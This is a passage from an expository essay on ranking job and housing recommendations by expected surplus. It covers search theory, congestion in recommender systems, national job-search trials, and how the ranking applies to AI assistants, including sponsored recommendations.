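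A service could also show two lists, one ranked by Γ and the other by utility alone, with the estimated odds beside each vacancy. This would leave the choice with the job seeker, who might want to try for a better job even at poor odds. The second list would probably differ from the first, since the French rankings by stated criteria and by predicted hires had little in common. But it would consist largely of jobs she was unlikely to get. Those vacancies are the most likely to harm an overconfident person, so the list's value would depend on whether she believed the odds.

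The size of these gaps in the French system isn't yet clear. Bied and colleagues call fairness a central concern, but they don't compare men's and women's lists in the two experiments. J-PAL's *Recommender System in the Labor-Market* describes a planned study with France Travail of whether the algorithms rank women or people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods too low. To interpret a gap, the researchers will need to separate differences in what people want from differences in how employers treat them, but hiring records don't distinguish the two.

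## Choosing when only a few attempts are possible

A job seeker's prospects depend on how many applications she can make and which vacancies she sees. Alfonso Naya and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the median French job seeker needs 12 applications for an even chance of a job if she follows a list ranked by her predicted chance of being hired, and 54 if she follows one ranked by her stated preferences. With only five applications, she would have about a 25% chance of a job using the first list and a 6% chance using the second.

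When the researchers replaced each person's best-matching vacancy with the one she was most likely to get, the share of vacancies that paid at least the minimum she wanted fell by about 50 percentage points. The contracts also tended to be shorter than she wanted.

Both totals may be too low, because they assume that every application has the same chance of success. In the agency's records, the odds of success were about 70% lower from a person's eleventh application onwards than for her first. Accounting for this decline raises the totals from 12 to roughly 22 and from 54 to roughly 90. Alfonso Naya and colleagues call the decline weariness, but it may also be a selection effect, in which people with strengths that the records don't show get hired early, leaving those with worse prospects to make the later applications.

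Γ, the expected gain from showing a vacancy, is the right score when places on the list are scarce, but the best order can be different when attempts or time are scarce.

### Applying for one job at a time

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved the problem of a person who can try several options in turn but keep only one. He describes the options as closed boxes that Pandora pays to open. Each box gets an index that depends only on that box. Pandora opens the boxes in order, starting with the highest index, and stops when she has found something worth more than the index of every box still closed.

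For a job, the index is easy to derive. Suppose she already has a sure offer worth *z*. Applying for a job with utility *U* costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p*, and otherwise leaves her with *z*. She is indifferent between applying and stopping when z = pU + (1 − p)z − c, which gives

z = U − c/p

The last term is the average cost of one success. If all the jobs are equally good, the rule is to start with the one with the highest chance of success per unit of cost.

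A job seeker is considering two jobs, X and Y, and applying for either lowers her utility by 0.3. Relative to having no job, X has a utility of 10 and Y has a utility of 6. Her application would succeed with probability 0.1 for X and 0.5 for Y. If she can apply for only one, Y is much better, with an expected gain of 0.5 × 6 − 0.3 = 2.7, compared with 0.1 × 10 − 0.3 = 0.7 for X.

If she can apply for both in turn, she should start with X, whose index is 7 compared with 5.4 for Y. Starting with X gives her 0.7 plus a 90% chance of going on to Y, which is worth 2.7, for a total of 3.13. Starting with Y gives 3.10 if she can keep an offer from Y while she tries for X.

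In both orders she ends up with X if X accepts her, and otherwise with Y if Y accepts her. The expected prize is therefore 3.7 either way, and only the cost differs. If she starts with Y, she always pays for two applications, because even after Y accepts her, a 10% chance of moving from 6 to 10 is worth more than the 0.3 it costs to apply for X. If she starts with X, she can skip Y the one time in ten that X accepts her, which saves 0.03 on average. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives the same explanation for a similar example: the searcher learns more about what to do next by opening the apparently worse box first.

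It can be best to try a long shot first even when it looks worse on every ordinary measure. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. It does better to start with the one that costs more, takes longer, has a lower expected reward and is riskier. But the gain is again small, at 56.3 compared with 55.9 for the reverse order.

For X and Y, small changes in the assumptions reverse the order:

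- If there is more than about a 1.4% chance that a rejection will make her give up, she should start with Y.
- If waiting for each reply reduces the value of everything that follows by 4% or more, she should also start with Y.
- If each application costs more than 0.5 instead of 0.3, Y has the higher index.

Starting with X gains her only 0.03 if everything goes to plan, but loses her 2.0 if she never makes a second application. Weitzman notes that his model leaves out binding time limits and warns that the rule does not extend easily to other cases. A job seeker who may run out of time or morale is usually safer starting with the option that has the higher expected gain.

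### Choosing the list and ordering the attempts

Weitzman's index puts vacancies in the same order as the surplus Δ, which is a vacancy's utility minus its reservation utility. In the model of Bied and colleagues,

Δ = U − (k̄ + R̄)/p − (rV₀ − R̄)

The last bracket is the same for all of a person's vacancies, so it doesn't affect their order. The rest is Weitzman's index, with *c* replaced by the combined cost of applying and being rejected.

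Γ gives a different order because it also multiplies by the success probability, *p*. Without taste shocks, and with an outside option of zero, Γ is the value of a single application and equals *p* times the index, or 0.7 for X and 2.7 for Y. A vacancy uses up its place on a list whether or not it leads to a job, so a low success probability counts against it in full. When she can try everything in turn, she loses only the cost of applying if an attempt fails, and her other options stay open, so the success probability matters only through the average cost of a success.

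A service could therefore choose ten vacancies by Γ and suggest that the job seeker apply in order of Δ. After reading the advertisements, she knows her taste shocks ε and can improve on that order by using Δ + ε. Ordering the list by Δ makes sense only if she will read all of it and keep applying. If she is likely to stop after the third vacancy, places near the top are scarce too, and the service should order the list by Γ.

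### Applying for several jobs at once

People often can't wait for one answer before making the next attempt. A student may have to send all her college applications by the same deadline. In *Simultaneous Search*, Chade and Smith (2006) worked out which set of options to choose when a person can accept only one of those that succeed and takes the best.

An application is then useful only if no better one succeeds. The value of a set is therefore a sum with one term for each option: its utility multiplied by the probability that it succeeds and by the probability that every better option fails.

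Suppose a person can make two applications, and ignore their cost for now. Option A has a utility of 10 and a success probability of 0.3. B has a utility of 6 and C has a utility of 5.9, both with a success probability of 0.6. A is worth 3.00, B 3.60 and C 3.54, so ranking the options individually would put B and C first. But that pair is worth only 3.60 + 0.4 × 3.54 = 5.02, while A and B together are worth 3.00 + 0.7 × 3.60 = 5.52.

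By itself, C is a better choice than A, but it adds less to B. If B accepts her, C is useless because it is slightly worse than B. A is useful even when B accepts her, because she prefers A to B.

Chade and Smith proved that a simple procedure finds the best set. It starts with the best single option, then repeatedly adds whichever option raises the set's value most, and stops when the next addition is worth less than it costs. In the example, the procedure starts with B. Adding A would raise the set's value by 1.92 and adding C would raise it by 1.42, so A comes next. Adding C after that would contribute only 0.99, so she should stop at two if each application costs 1. For 20 options, the procedure needs at most 210 comparisons, although there are more than a million possible sets.

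When a person must apply to several options at once, the best set is at least as ambitious as the options with the highest individual expected values, and at most as ambitious as those she would try first if she could apply in turn. Chade and Smith illustrate this with three colleges. The best has a utility of 1 and admits the student with probability 0.1, the middle one has a utility of 0.5 and admits her with probability 0.9, and the last has a utility of 0.48 and is certain to admit her. The last two have the highest expected values. If she must send two applications together, she should choose the best and the last. If she can apply in turn at a cost of 0.05 each, she should try the best and then the middle one.

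A person who has already applied for several similar safe options also gains more from a long shot than from another safe option. After three applications like B, a fourth would add 0.23, while the long shot A would add 1.32. A list of ten nearly identical safe options is therefore a poor use of ten applications.

These effects are small when success is rare. At the 5.6% success rate implied by the 12-application estimate, two applications both succeed only about three times in a thousand. The effects matter more for college places, or for flats in a town where landlords accept most applicants.

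### When one rejection makes others more likely

The procedure assumes that acceptances are independent, so that a rejection by one college doesn't change the chance of admission at another. Chade and Smith say this can hold when a student knows her own ability and each college assesses it with its own random errors. The assumption fails if employers share screening software, or if they all react badly to the same gap in a CV.

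Suppose A accepts only people whom B would also accept, while C decides independently. Each one's probability of success stays the same, but the values of the pairs change.

| Pair | All decisions independent | A accepts only people B would accept |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5.52 | 4.80 |
| A and C | 5.48 | 5.48 |
| B and C | 5.02 | 5.02 |

B is now a poor backup for A, since B often accepts her when she already has A. The best pair is A and C, but the step-by-step procedure misses it because it starts with B and then adds C.

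Correlation can also justify applying to a safety school, an option chosen mainly because it is likely to accept the applicant. In the working-paper version, Chade and Smith advise applicants to take risks instead of insuring themselves, unless their chances of success are positively correlated. Job seekers' chances may usually be correlated in this way. The French surveys found that many people misjudge their prospects, and a person who overestimates her ability will overestimate her chances everywhere. From her point of view, a rejection from one employer makes rejections from others more likely.

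When she applies to jobs one at a time, an early rejection should lower her estimate of her chances at the remaining ones. Weitzman's rule does not account for this, because each box's index stays fixed until she opens that box.

### What an attempt costs

The cost of trying affects the order because the index divides it by the success probability. Suppose someone reads slowly and finds forms difficult, so her cost per application is 0.9 instead of 0.3. X's index falls from 7 to 1, while Y's falls only from 5.4 to 4.2. She should start with Y, although someone with the same tastes and chances but a cost of 0.3 should start with X.

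Money is easier to measure than time because a service can look up fees and fares. But ten euros matter more to someone with little money, so the same fee lowers utility more for some people than for others. A website can record how long someone spends on a form, but people may do much of the work elsewhere. Literacy affects how long a form takes and also the outcome, since a badly completed form is more likely to fail.

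Discouragement is harder to measure. Bied and colleagues give each rejection a fixed cost *R*, but they can estimate only the sum of *R* and *k*, the cost of applying. The sum is enough to rank vacancies with equal costs, but not to work out how to reduce those costs, because a shorter form lowers *k* while a considerate reply from the employer might lower *R*. A fixed *R* also leaves out the harm when someone gives up and loses the value of every application she would have made. A service could look for this harm by recording how often people stop applying after a rejection, although people who are rejected may differ in other ways from those who are hired.

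People who must apply all at once face another difficulty when some applications take more time or money than others. Chade and Smith's procedure can fail in this situation, though it works when the total time and money spent depend only on the number of applications. If one form takes two minutes and another takes a weekend, simply subtracting each form's time at each step is not enough.

### Whether people act on advice

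Research on algorithmic recourse also has to measure the effort of acting. Recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision from an automated system, such as raising her income to get a refused loan approved. Designers usually assume that making the changes guarantees the new decision. The success probability is then one, so the main uncertainty is whether the changes are worth the effort to her.

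*Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) models that decision much as Bied and colleagues model an application. The applicant sees what the lender requires, learns her own cost, and acts only if approval is worth that cost. The random variable is her cost, rather than her taste for the outcome as in Bied and colleagues' model.

Most methods for generating recourse instead look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. They may measure size by counting the changes or adding up their amounts. Their designers assume that people find smaller changes easier and are more willing to make them.

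Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this with 362 people interested in a car loan. Participants imagined applying for a loan worth a third of their annual income. All were refused and then rated five plans for getting approval, which the researchers built from the participant's own profile and those of people with higher incomes. Willingness to accept a plan was unrelated to the size of the changes it required. Willingness to act on a plan was highest for the smallest changes and about the same for all larger ones.

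This is probably because the size of a change is a poor measure of effort. The plans could include starting to use LinkedIn or gaining work experience abroad, and a simple count treats each as one change. The study also measured what people said they would do in an imagined situation, so it can't show how many would have followed the advice.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, propose judging such advice by its average benefit over everyone, counting zero, as Γ does, for anyone who doesn't follow it. But the benefit can include gains to others, such as the lender's interest, and the formula doesn't explicitly subtract the person's effort.

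Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley also ran a version of the car-loan study with 14 AI models in place of people, using different loan data. All the models gave lower willingness ratings to plans with larger changes, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.76. They count this as agreement with the human study. But the human ratings were flat except for the smallest changes, so a model whose ratings fall steadily may be repeating the designers' assumption instead of predicting what people would do.

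Asking people about their own costs is more direct. In *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022) criticize most methods for assuming that an action costs everyone the same. Their system asks questions chosen to be as informative as possible and updates its estimate of the person's costs after each answer. In tests on real-world datasets, it found good plans after a handful of questions, but it still needs testing with real users.

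People may find it easier to compare two actions than to put a number on either. A person may not know how many points of utility she would lose by taking a driving course, but she can say whether it would be harder than moving house. The Bradley–Terry model turns many such judgements into a numerical cost for each action. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) found in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that methods based on this model performed best, but only when language models supplied additional judgements. Those additional judgements could reproduce general ideas about effort while missing what is hard for a particular person.

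*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) separates hard limits, which rule out an action for a given person however good it is, from soft ones, which only make it less attractive to her. Someone who can't leave a sick parent needs a list without distant jobs, but someone who dislikes commuting may accept a distant job if it is good enough.

Researchers can also ask people to judge the finished advice. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) tests a questionnaire about how usable the information is. Its ratings agreed with those of other participants who compared pieces of advice in pairs. In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), annotators played 100 invented users with stated preferences. They said that 60% of the plans from a method designed for uncertain costs were reasonable, compared with 33% from an older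 method.

A job service could measure the cost of applying more directly by giving a random half of its users a shorter form. In the job-search model, reducing the cost of an application raises the surplus by the reduction divided by *p*, the probability of success. When *p* is 5.6%, the surplus rises by about 18 times the reduction. If the model is right, the shorter form should raise the surplus most for vacancies where applicants are least likely to succeed.

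## Competition when many people get the same advice

The formula for Γ doesn't account for competition between applicants. As Bied and colleagues acknowledge, a system that ranks vacancies by Γ may therefore recommend the same vacancy to many people and cause congestion, which lowers the success probabilities used in the ranking.

### One vacancy and a hundred readers

Take the vacancy from the first worked example, with *U* = 0, *p* = 0.2 and a combined cost k̄ + R̄ of 0.1. Suppose *p* is the chance that the employer finds an applicant suitable, and the employer picks at random among suitable applicants. Readers don't know how many others have seen the vacancy, so 37.8% of them apply, as before.

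Each reader has a 7.55% chance of both applying and being suitable. If *n* people see the vacancy, the employer fills it with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0755)ⁿ. Dividing this by the expected number of applicants, 0.378*n*, gives an applicant's true chance of getting the job. The earlier formula for people who overestimate their chances then gives the value to each reader.

| People who see the vacancy | Expected applicants | An applicant's chance | Value to each reader | Total value |
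|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 0.144 | 0.058 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 9.4 | 0.091 | 0.023 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 18.9 | 0.052 | −0.003 | −0.17 |
| 100 | 37.8 | 0.026 | −0.020 | −2.02 |

An applicant's chance of getting the job falls from 20% when one reader sees the vacancy to 2.6% when a hundred do. With a hundred readers, the average one would be better off not seeing the vacancy.

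Ranking separately for each person can produce this situation. Suppose there are 100 job seekers and 100 vacancies like this one, except that one vacancy is very slightly better for everybody. Each person's list has room for one vacancy. Ranking separately puts the better vacancy on every list, so everyone loses 0.020 and the employers fill at most one job. If the system gave each person a different vacancy, everyone would gain about 0.095 and the employers would fill 7.6 jobs on average.

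Job seekers do better when they know how much competition they face, because fewer of them apply. In the example, 16% of the hundred readers would apply, each with a 6% chance of getting the job. Seeing the vacancy would be worth 0.0105 to each of them, which is positive but only a ninth of what a vacancy of their own would be worth.

Real recommender systems concentrate their recommendations on a few vacancies. *Congestion-Avoiding Job Recommendation with Optimal Transport* (Bied, Perennes and colleagues, 2021) tested a hiring-prediction model on 110,000 logistics job seekers and 14,200 vacancies around Paris. Only 13% of the vacancies ranked first for anyone, and each of those ranked first for about 60 people on average. Using other French records, Alfonso Naya and colleagues recalculated each person's chance of being hired to account for everyone else who would see the same vacancy. The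 chances fell substantially, so a test that ignores competition makes such a system look better than it would be if everyone used it.

### Spreading recommendations with optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of finding the lowest-cost way to move a quantity from one set of places to another, such as coal from mines to power stations. A recommender system can use it to spread job seekers across vacancies.

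Suppose Ana would have a 30% chance of getting job A and a 25% chance of getting job B if nobody else applied. Ben's chances are 28% and 10%. If the jobs are ranked separately for each person, both Ana and Ben are advised to apply for A. If they do, and the employer tosses a coin when both are suitable, Ana's chance is 25.8% and Ben's is 23.8%, and nobody applies for B. If Ana applies for B and Ben for A instead, their chances are 25% and 28%. The expected number of hires rises from 0.496 to 0.53, but Ana's chance falls slightly.

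The method of Bied, Perennes and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary recommender system to score every pair of job seeker and vacancy.
2. Convert the scores into costs, so that a good match has a low cost.
3. Give every job seeker the same total share of recommendations, and every vacancy the same total share of job seekers. Then find the plan that meets these totals at the lowest cost. A vacancy with several openings can have a larger share.
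4. Rank each person's vacancies by the shares in the plan.

With millions of pairs, the third step would take too long to solve exactly, so the researchers add a smoothing term that favours plans with more even shares. A computer can solve the smoothed problem by rescaling each person's shares to the right total, then each vacancy's, and repeating until both are right. In the example, if the cost is minus the chance of success and the smoothing weight is 0.05, the plan gives 79% of Ana's share to B. A smaller weight would bring this closer to 100%.

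The rescaling multiplies all of a vacancy's shares by the same factor, which is low if the vacancy is popular. This works like a price. It moves the popular vacancy down people's lists, but those who match it much better than they match any other vacancy may still see it first.

The method spread the recommendations across more vacancies in the Paris data but made them considerably less accurate. With one setting, the share of vacancies on at least one person's top-ten list rose from 25% to 41%, but the share of people whose actual new job was in their top ten fell from 31.4% to 15.3%. The share whose new job was in their top hundred fell much less, from 61.6% to 56.0%, so many of the jobs that left the top ten had only moved further down the list.

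This accuracy measure probably exaggerates the harm to job seekers. It counts a recommendation as a success only if the person took that job in the past, so recommending another job they could have got counts as a failure. In the simulation by Alfonso Naya and colleagues, optimal transport also seemed to lower people's chances until the researchers allowed for competition. Once they did, the overall distribution of chances was better than with separate rankings, although some individuals could still lose, as Ana does.

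*ReCon* (Mashayekhi, Lijffijt and colleagues, 2023) builds optimal transport into the training of the recommender system instead of applying it afterwards. The system minimises a weighted sum of its errors in predicting applications and the transport cost of its scores. Training takes longer, but the model can learn from new applications without a separate redistribution step.

*JoLA* (Nathan, Bied and colleagues, 2025) compares ReCon with its own method on applications from the job site CareerBuilder, covering 3,876 job seekers and 4,337 vacancies. Each person received ten recommendations, so an equal distribution would have shown each vacancy to about nine people. An ordinary system showed 35% of vacancies to at least eight people, and ReCon raised this to 38% with almost no loss of accuracy. One version of JoLA, which directly penalises neglecting vacancies, reached 64%, but the share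 of people whose top ten included at least one job they actually applied for fell from 55% to 49%.

The distribution therefore became much more even, with a modest loss of accuracy. But the test used past applications, so it can't show whether more people would find work. A neglected vacancy may have poor pay, or it may be a good job that few people have noticed, and only the second kind is worth promoting.

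### Optimising all the rankings together

Equal shares are a rough remedy, because one vacancy may need only a single excellent applicant while another needs twenty applicants to find someone suitable. Su and colleagues instead choose everyone's rankings together to maximize the expected number of matches, meaning applications that get a positive reply, such as an interview.

The method starts with estimates of how likely each candidate is to want each job and how likely each employer is to want each candidate. For a trial set of rankings, it calculates the chance that each candidate notices each job and applies. It then estimates each applicant's place in the employer's pile by adding up the chances that better-suited candidates also apply. An applicant likely to be far down the pile has little chance of a reply, even if the employer would have liked her. The chances of a match, added up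 over all pairs, give the expected number of matches for that set of rankings. The computer adjusts all the rankings slightly to raise this number, then repeats the process.

To run faster, the method uses each applicant's expected position in the pile instead of considering every position she might have. If attention falls steeply at first and then levels off, as is usually assumed, the resulting total is never too high.

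In a small example from the paper, the arrangement with more expected matches leaves one candidate worse off. Three candidates each look at only the first job on their list, and three employers each look at only one applicant. One arrangement gives two candidates a certain match and the third a 1% chance, for a total of 2.01 expected matches. Another gives one candidate a certain match and the other two a 90% chance each, for a total of 2.8. Under the second arrangement, the third candidate's chance of a match is 89 percentage points higher, but one of the first two candidates' chances is 10 points lower.

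In simulated markets with 150 candidates and 100 employers, the benefit of the joint method depended on how much people's tastes overlapped. When everyone agreed on which employers and candidates were best, the joint method produced 118 expected matches, compared with 92 for a ranking by mutual interest, which multiplies the two sides' probabilities. When tastes were random, the two methods did equally well. A service whose users want different things therefore has little to gain from the extra computation.

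The researchers also tested the method on estimated preferences from a conference networking system with 925 users and a dating site with 1,000.

| Ranking | Expected matches, conference | Expected matches, dating site |
|---|---|---|
| Each user's own interest | 604 | 844 |
| Mutual interest | 764 | 957 |
| All rankings together | 824 | 1,199 |

These matches are calculated, since the users never saw the joint rankings. More than 88% of the conference participants would have gained compared with rankings by their own interest. On the dating site, few users would have gained by switching to the new rankings alone, but once everyone had them, most would have been better off keeping them. A service that has to win users one at a time could therefore find it hard to introduce a system that most of them would eventually like.

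The method counts all matches equally, so it has the same fault as ranking by predicted hires. A service could weight each match by how good the job is, but it would need to recalculate *p* and the application probability each time it changed the lists.

### What happened in three national trials

In the French trial with about 800,000 job seekers, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024, *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*) tested a system that allows for congestion. They worked with La Bonne Boîte, a website of the French public employment service that suggests firms likely to hire, even if the firms haven't advertised. They chose recommendations to maximise total expected employment. Their model favoured firms with many predicted hires, penalised occupations far from the job seeker's own, and assumed that a firm's hiring rises less than proportionally with the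 applications it receives.

In late 2019, about 534,000 job seekers received recommendations by email and were compared with 267,000 who received none. The recommendations drew on about 40,000 establishments. Over four months, they had no clear effect on whether people found a job of any kind. Short-term hiring rose by 0.14 percentage points from a base of about 15%, a relative increase of about 1%. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the evidence even for this effect is weak.

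The recommended firms seem to have been well chosen. About one application in 143 to them succeeded, 2.7 times the estimated rate of one in 386 for all firms on the site. But the emails raised the share of recommended firms that people applied to by only about one percentage point, to 7.3%. These figures rely on a survey with a 26% response rate.

The researchers also tested for congestion by recommending some firms to about 41 job seekers each and others to about 85. The success rate was 0.77% in the first group and 0.66% in the second, a fall of 13%. This is in the expected direction but larger than congestion alone can explain. The extra recommendations increased applications by about 4%, so the success rate would have fallen by only about 4% even if the firms had hired nobody extra.

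*How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) reports a year-long trial of a recommendation system on Sweden's largest job board, with 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. The system ranked vacancies by predicted interest, which it learned from clicks, and recommended those that people with similar click histories had viewed. The researchers randomly chose which users saw recommendations and which vacancies the system could recommend.

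Users who saw recommendations had about 0.7% higher employment over the following six months. Ranking by clicks can therefore help people find work, although ranking by a better target would probably help more, for the reasons given in earlier sections.

The Swedish researchers also separated congestion from other effects. Employment in the recommended jobs rose by about 2%. It would have risen by 3.1% if the extra applications had succeeded as often as the others, but their lower success rate reduced the gain by about one percentage point. Congestion reduced it by only about 0.05 points. Recommendable vacancies received just 2% more applications, so there was little extra competition to measure. The benefit was larger for vacancies that got fewer clicks from users without recommendations, which supports sending people to less popular jobs.

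The Danish trial found much more congestion. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, studied about 92,000 people on unemployment benefits, who had to log in to the official job site every week. One group saw the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations. Another saw suggestions for other occupations, based on the most common moves unemployed people had made in the past. A third saw both. No version ranked individual vacancies.

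The researchers varied the share of people who received advice from region to region. Where fewer than half received it, either kind of advice alone raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5% over the next year. Where more than three quarters received it, recipients did no better than people without advice. Job applications suggest this was because recipients in those regions faced more competition from one another in the occupations they applied for. People without advice faced less competition, and may even have benefited.

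A trial that gave advice to a small part of Denmark would have shown a large benefit, but a national service based on that trial might have achieved nothing. The results may differ from Sweden's because Danish job seekers with the same target occupation got suggestions from the same short list, while the Swedish system gave users personal lists drawn from hundreds of thousands of vacancies. The Danish advice also had a much larger effect on the people who received it, so competition had a larger benefit to undo.

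The larger, ongoing France Travail trial should show whether recommendations of individual vacancies have the same problem. Vadore sends recommendations to about 90% of job seekers in some local job markets and 25% in others. If recipients gain less in the 90% markets than in the 25% markets, congestion is a likely reason. The team also plans to test versions designed to avoid congestion.

### When AI makes applying cheaper

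Language models can write a cover letter in seconds, and automated tools can fill in the forms. In the job-search model, this lowers *k*, the cost of applying. If *k* falls for only one person, the effect on her is entirely good. Her reservation utility falls, so more vacancies are worth an application. But if *k* falls for everyone, employers receive more applications for the same number of jobs, and *p* falls too.

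In the example with 100 readers, suppose the readers know how much competition they face, and AI cuts the combined cost of applying and rejection from 0.1 to 0.02.

| Who uses AI to apply | Applicant's chance | Value to an AI user | Value to someone without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.0% | – | 0.0105 |
| One person | 6.0% | 0.0326 | 0.0105 |
| Everyone, or all but one | 3.0% | 0.0122 | 0.0010 |

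The value of seeing the vacancy triples for the first person to use AI. Once everyone uses it, the number of applicants roughly doubles, from 16 to 34, and *p* halves. Each person is only 16% better off than when nobody used AI, despite an 80% fall in costs. A person who still writes applications by hand loses nine tenths of the original value, so almost everyone has a reason to use the tools.

This calculation assumes that the employer can still tell who is suitable. A letter that takes an evening to write may show that an applicant is serious and understands the job, but this signal weakens if anyone can produce a good letter in seconds. Suppose the employer has time for five interviews. If the letters help it choose applicants so that half of those interviewed are suitable, it fills the job 97% of the time. If all the letters look alike and it picks at random, only a fifth are suitable,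 and it fills the job 67% of the time. Seeing the vacancy would then be worth 0.0080 to each reader, down from 0.0105 before AI, even though applying takes less effort.

Employers could ask for something harder to automate, such as a supervised test. This would raise *k* again, but it could also restore the lost information. A job site could instead limit how many applications each person can send. People would then save their applications for the jobs they most wanted or were most likely to get, so employers could again learn something from receiving one. A limit would be hardest on people with low chances everywhere, who need the most attempts.

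Recommender systems would need to adjust as well. A system that learned *p* from applications sent before the tools spread would overestimate everyone's chances. The error would matter most for vacancies that attract many automatic applications. If those vacancies are mainly at well-known employers with short application forms, the system would rank them too high and send them still more applicants.

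### Which suggestions people compete for

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Nathan and colleagues apply the term to vacancies, since usually only one person can have each job. Flats and clinic appointments are also rival. If a service recommends one flat to a hundred people, up to 99 may waste an afternoon on a viewing. Once someone books a clinic appointment, nobody else can get it, so the service needs immediate notice of the booking.

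Recipes and tax rules are non-rival, like songs on a streaming service, so ranking them separately for each person causes no congestion, no matter how many people get the same suggestion.

To tell whether an option is rival, a service can check whether one user's success would make it harder to get, or less worth having, for the next user. A benefit that the government must pay to everyone who qualifies is non-rival, but a grant from a fixed fund is rival, even if the application forms look the same. A quiet road is open to every driver, but it is still rival because it stops being quiet if a navigation service sends them all there.

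Separate rankings do little harm, even for a rival option, if the number of people likely to act on the advice is small compared with the number of places. In the example at the start of this section, recommending the vacancy to a second person lowers an applicant's chance only from 20% to 19%. A small service can therefore treat *p* as fixed, but a service with millions of users can do so only if it spreads its recommendations widely or few people follow them.

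## Applying the ranking to AI assistants

A job site recommends jobs. An AI assistant may get a request for a job, a flat or a government benefit, and some assistants can make the attempt themselves. The argument for giving them the same ranking rule has five premises:

1. The assistant should serve the user's welfare.
2. A suggestion is worth something to her only if she can obtain what it suggests.
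3. The assistant can estimate how good each option would be for her and how likely an attempt is to succeed.
4. The assistant knows which options exist.
5. She sees each option before anyone acts on it, and she can decline.

If all five premises are true, Bied and colleagues' reasoning about vacancies applies to anything that someone else must grant, and the assistant should rank its suggestions by expected surplus, Γ. They make the argument only for job seekers who use a public employment service, where most of the premises are easy to accept. For an assistant, any of the five can be false. The formula also does not account for competition between users, so an assistant that ranked by it would have the same limitation.

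### A flat on a low income

Suppose a hospital cleaner is staying in a friend's spare room and asks an assistant to find her a home she can afford. Each term of the model corresponds to something in her search.

| Term | In her search |
|---|---|
| Utility, *U* | How good life there would be each month, after she has paid the rent |
| Success probability, *p* | The chance that the landlord accepts her if she applies |
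| Taste shock, ε | What she notices and the assistant doesn't know, such as a noisy stairwell or an aunt in the next street |
| Cost of applying, *k* | An afternoon off work for the viewing, and the time it takes to collect payslips and references |
| Cost of rejection, *R* | The disappointment, and any fee she can't get back |
| Outside option, *rV*₀ | The spare room, plus the homes she may still find |
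| Reservation utility, *U*∗(*p*) | How good a home must be to justify applying at those odds |
| Surplus, Δ | How far the home is above or below that level |
| Expected-surplus index, Γ | What she gains on average from seeing the listing |

A higher rent lowers both the utility, because she has less money for everything else, and the success probability, because landlords often check income.

Waiting lists fit the model less well. The model assumes every application is settled at once, but an applicant for public housing may wait for years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a five-year wait reduces the value of getting the flat by 22%. But the applicant can rent somewhere else in the meantime, which the model also leaves out.

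The next table ranks three invented homes, using the same values as the earlier worked examples (σ = 1 and k̄ + R̄ = 0.1). In one column she has to leave the spare room soon, and in the other she can stay as long as she likes, which raises the value of her outside option by 1.

| Home | *U* | *p* | Γ if she must leave soon | Γ if she can stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room in a shared house | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.330 | 0.155 |
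| Small flat on the outskirts | 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.297 | 0.179 |
| Flat near the hospital | 4.0 | 0.03 | 0.032 | 0.016 |

The shared house should come first if she has to leave soon, but if she can stay, she has time to wait and the small flat should come first. An assistant that knows her budget and tastes but not her current situation could easily get the order wrong. But it can ask her, which is easier to do in a conversation than in a search form.

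Conversation generally helps an assistant estimate utility, because people can explain what they care about. It helps much less with the probability of success. The French researchers estimated that probability from thousands of recorded applications, but an assistant seldom learns what happened after it gave advice. It has a better chance of estimating the probability for benefits and other options where published rules determine the outcome, because it can read the rules.

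### Who the ranking serves

Bied and colleagues could assume that a public employment service wants to help job seekers. A company that runs an assistant may also want to earn money from the businesses it recommends. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a food court where restaurants pay to influence an assistant's suggestions. The platform maximises the sum of the advertisers' value and the users' satisfaction. Pushy promotion can annoy users, which limits how much the platform promotes restaurants, but it can still make a worse suggestion if a restaurant gains enough from it.

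A modest commission could change the cleaner's list. Suppose she must leave soon, the landlord of the small flat pays the company a commission if she signs a lease, and the company weighs this income equally with her gain. She has about a 13% chance of applying for the flat and getting it, so a commission worth 0.26 on the utility scale is enough to lift the flat above the shared house. A commission on signed leases still gives the company a reason to avoid hopeless suggestions, which a fee for each click does not.

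Paid influence may also be hard to see, because an assistant can work a brand into its prose, whereas a classic search advertisement appears in a marked position on the page. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes selling influence over the model's internal units, called neurons. The more neurons the system adjusts for an advertiser, the more prominent the advertiser's brand becomes in the answers.

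Users can partly protect themselves from sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on these recommendations, using twelve models. Adding a user prompt of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the effect of sponsorship on every model, except in the experiments with harmful sponsored products. However, users will only add such a prompt if they suspect a problem. All three papers study what is technically possible, so they don't show how often commercial assistants accept payment for recommendations.

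### Which options the assistant thinks exist

France Travail ranks vacancies from its own database, but an AI assistant has to work out what the options are from the request and whatever else it can find. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an assistant that can misidentify the options.

In Kops and Tsakas's model, the user faces a menu of options. The assistant replaces the menu with its own reading of it, then recommends the option it ranks highest in that reading. The reading may leave out options that are on the menu or include options that aren't. They give the example of a user who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation. The assistant has a broader idea of economics than she does, and recommends an article from a political science journal.

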